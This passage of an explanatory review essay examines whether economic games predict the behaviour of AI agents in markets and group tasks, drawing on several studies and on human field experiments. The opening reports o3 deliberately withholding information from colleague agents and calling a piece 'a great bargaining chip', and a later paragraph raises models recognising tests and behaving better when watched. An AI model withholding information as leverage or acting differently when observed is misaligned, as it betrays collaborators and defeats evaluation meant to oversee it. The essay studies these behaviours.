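| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 did almost perfectly once it could count on getting answers, so it clearly knew how to ask for information and use it. About 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid agents a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled. It is hard to explain all this without concluding that o3 held information back on purpose.

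A prisoner's dilemma might not reveal whether a model withholds information when it has nothing to gain from doing so. In the dilemma, a selfish player defects because defecting raises its own score. How often a model defects may therefore not predict whether it will help its colleagues or withhold information from them.

Affonso tested three of these models, though not o3. GPT-4.1 mini cooperated most in the dilemmas, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then GPT-5 mini. They ranked in the same order for answering requests when nothing was automated, at 77, 66 and 45 per cent, but in the opposite order for completing tasks. The dilemma score seems to have reflected their willingness to help but not their competence. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, submitted only 11 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information. However, with only three models, rankings can easily match by chance, and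 Gemini answered more requests than GPT-4.1 mini when software made the requests.

The evidence of deliberate withholding is much weaker for o3-mini. With nothing automated, it answered 95 per cent of requests and wrote almost nothing about holding information back. It did far worse when software made the requests, but agents still had to submit their own tasks in that version. o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it could have, down from 95 per cent. It may have been overwhelmed, because the software asked every holder of a missing piece in every round. The researchers go too far in attributing any shortfall in this version to a failure to share.

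All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Clearer instructions greatly helped some of the eight. GPT-5 mini's output doubled when agents were told to request what they need, send what others request and submit immediately.

### Results that come from the simulation

A group may also do poorly mainly because of the software its agents use, rather than their dispositions. In the group orders described earlier, agents often did not act on a colleague's request because the software had not yet delivered it. In Microsoft's market, customers' agents may have accepted the first proposal partly because the software let them pay before other proposals arrived.

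Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found a similar problem in a simulated hotel market. Agents negotiated the price of a room and extras such as breakfast or late checkout. Zhu and Chang tested two rules, one that stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and one that stopped them from making extras compulsory. Together, the rules seemed to raise welfare with all three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model.

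But the two versions of the market also differed in how buyers chose. Without the rules, the seller offered one package, and the buyer could only accept or reject it. With the rules, the seller listed extras separately and software picked the best combination for the buyer. Zhu and Chang repeated the experiment with the same offer format and method of choosing in both versions.

| Model size | Welfare gain, original test | Welfare gain, same format | 95% interval, same format |
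|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

Most of the apparent benefit for the smallest model came from the format. The remaining gains were unstable. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers with the largest gains at 14 billion parameters and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell from 229 to 38, with an interval that included zero. Some decline was to be expected, because the largest results in any batch tend to be partly luck.

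Another check was whether the sellers were really trying to make money. Sellers told to be self-interested earned 57.5 on average, but sellers under stronger pressure to make a profit earned only 33.8. With three buyers and two runs each, this is too little data to prove that pressure lowers earnings, but it does mean that one can't assume an agent maximises profit just because its prompt calls it a profit maximiser.

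Whether a rule looks good can depend on this assumption. Suppose a guest values breakfast at 15 and it costs the hotel 10. A better view is worth 5 to the guest and costs the hotel 20. Including breakfast raises welfare by 5, and including the view lowers it by 15. If the hotel knows these values and maximises profit, it will include only breakfast and charge up to 15 for it. The guest gains almost nothing, but total welfare is already as high as possible.

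Zhu and Chang programmed sellers of this kind and found that the rules gave buyers 44.0 more, left sellers 68.5 worse off and reduced welfare by 24.5. When they instead programmed sellers to force extras like the view on buyers, the rules gave buyers the same gain but raised welfare by 18.7. A study that reported only the buyers' gains would have missed this difference in welfare.

From this, Zhu and Chang derive four checks for market simulations. The agents should respond to the incentives they supposedly have, and the conditions should differ only in what is being tested. The effect should be larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the report should give each side's gains as well as the total. Several experiments discussed above fail at least one of these checks. Ng and Shen, for instance, ran each condition of their barter market only once. Anthropic's office market does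 better at keeping conditions comparable, since all four versions had the same people and goods, but it has no measure of total welfare.

The hotel study is weak as a general warning mainly because it used small, old models and had the same model play both buyer and seller. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that they haven't shown the same failures in frontier models. Two rounds of questions may also have been too few for sellers to take advantage of what they learned.

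The effects of a format can be real rather than artefacts, because real markets have formats too. Chupilkin found that market rules explained more of the variation in surplus than the choice of model did. A hotel platform could require sellers to list extras separately, and the original experiment gives some reason to think that buyers would benefit. The mistake in that experiment was attributing the result to rules other than separate listing.

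### What games predict about people

Economists have faced the same difficulty with human subjects for decades. The economist John List studied sports-card dealers in controlled games and in ordinary sales at card shows. In the games, dealers tended to reward a generous price with a better card. In ordinary sales, when they didn't know they were being studied, they did this far less often, and mainly if they were local dealers with a reputation to protect. Much of the apparent generosity in the games was therefore a response to the situation.

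Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested the link more directly by comparing the same people's choices in various games about sharing and cooperation with several things they did outside the laboratory and with what they said they had done in the past. According to the abstract of the published version, the games "do a poor job" of explaining either.

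Some evidence from fishermen does link individual scores in experiments to behavior outside the laboratory. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied men who earned most or all of their income from fishing grounds open to everyone, where anyone who overfishes reduces the whole group's present and future catch. Cooperativeness and patience in laboratory experiments were each related to how well a fisherman conserved the real resource. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who contributed more in a public goods experiment were, by their own account, more likely to denounce others for free-riding.

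These findings are compatible if games predict conduct best when they involve the same problem people face in the field. A fisherman deciding how much to take from a shared stock faces nearly the same choice as a player in a common-pool game. A trading-card dealer deciding which card to give a buyer must also consider future customers, whom the game may leave out.

### What carries over to models

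As with people, games probably predict the behavior of AI models better when they resemble the real setting. A firm that wants to predict how agents will share a computing budget should use a common-pool game in which the agents exchange messages and serve different users, rather than an average score from ten unrelated games.

Game scores predict people's later behaviour weakly partly because the scores are noisy, which is less of a problem for models. A person usually plays a laboratory game once or a few times, so their score is partly chance. This noise multiplies the correlation between scores and later behaviour by √r, where r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the true correlation is 0.5 and r is 0.36, researchers will observe only 0.3. A model can easily play the same game hundreds of times, which removes most of this noise.

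Repeating a game cannot make its score hold for a different version of the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* covers 12,000 pairs of players and five languages. The effect of changing the size of the payoffs depended on both the model and the language, so no single adjustment can correct for it. A firm could measure a model's cooperation precisely in English with small payoffs and still be wrong about how it would play in another language with large ones.

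The evidence from the fishermen also depends on lasting differences between individuals, which copies of a model mostly lack. In the road experiment, how often a person took the less crowded road in the first half of the session correlated strongly with how often they took it in the second half, at 0.73 and 0.81 under the two messages. For GPT agents, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.23. A comparable study would therefore need many different models, because a hundred copies of one model can't replace a hundred fishermen. Kumar and colleagues used 41 models and partly succeeded in predicting science reports, but many of those models were closely related.

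List found that dealers behaved better when they knew someone was watching or had a reputation to lose. An AI agent has no livelihood to protect, but it may likewise recognise a test, and it may have a record that future partners can see. A game score from an obvious test could therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. Nobody has yet run an equivalent of List's comparison on models, with the same agents in a game and in trades they believe to be real.

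Results from games between people poorly predict how people will treat agents. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge ways of dividing money. Participants rated divisions by a language model acting for someone as less appropriate than the same divisions by a person. They also thought it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's. An agent's offers may therefore be rejected more often than its principal's would be, even when the offers are the same.
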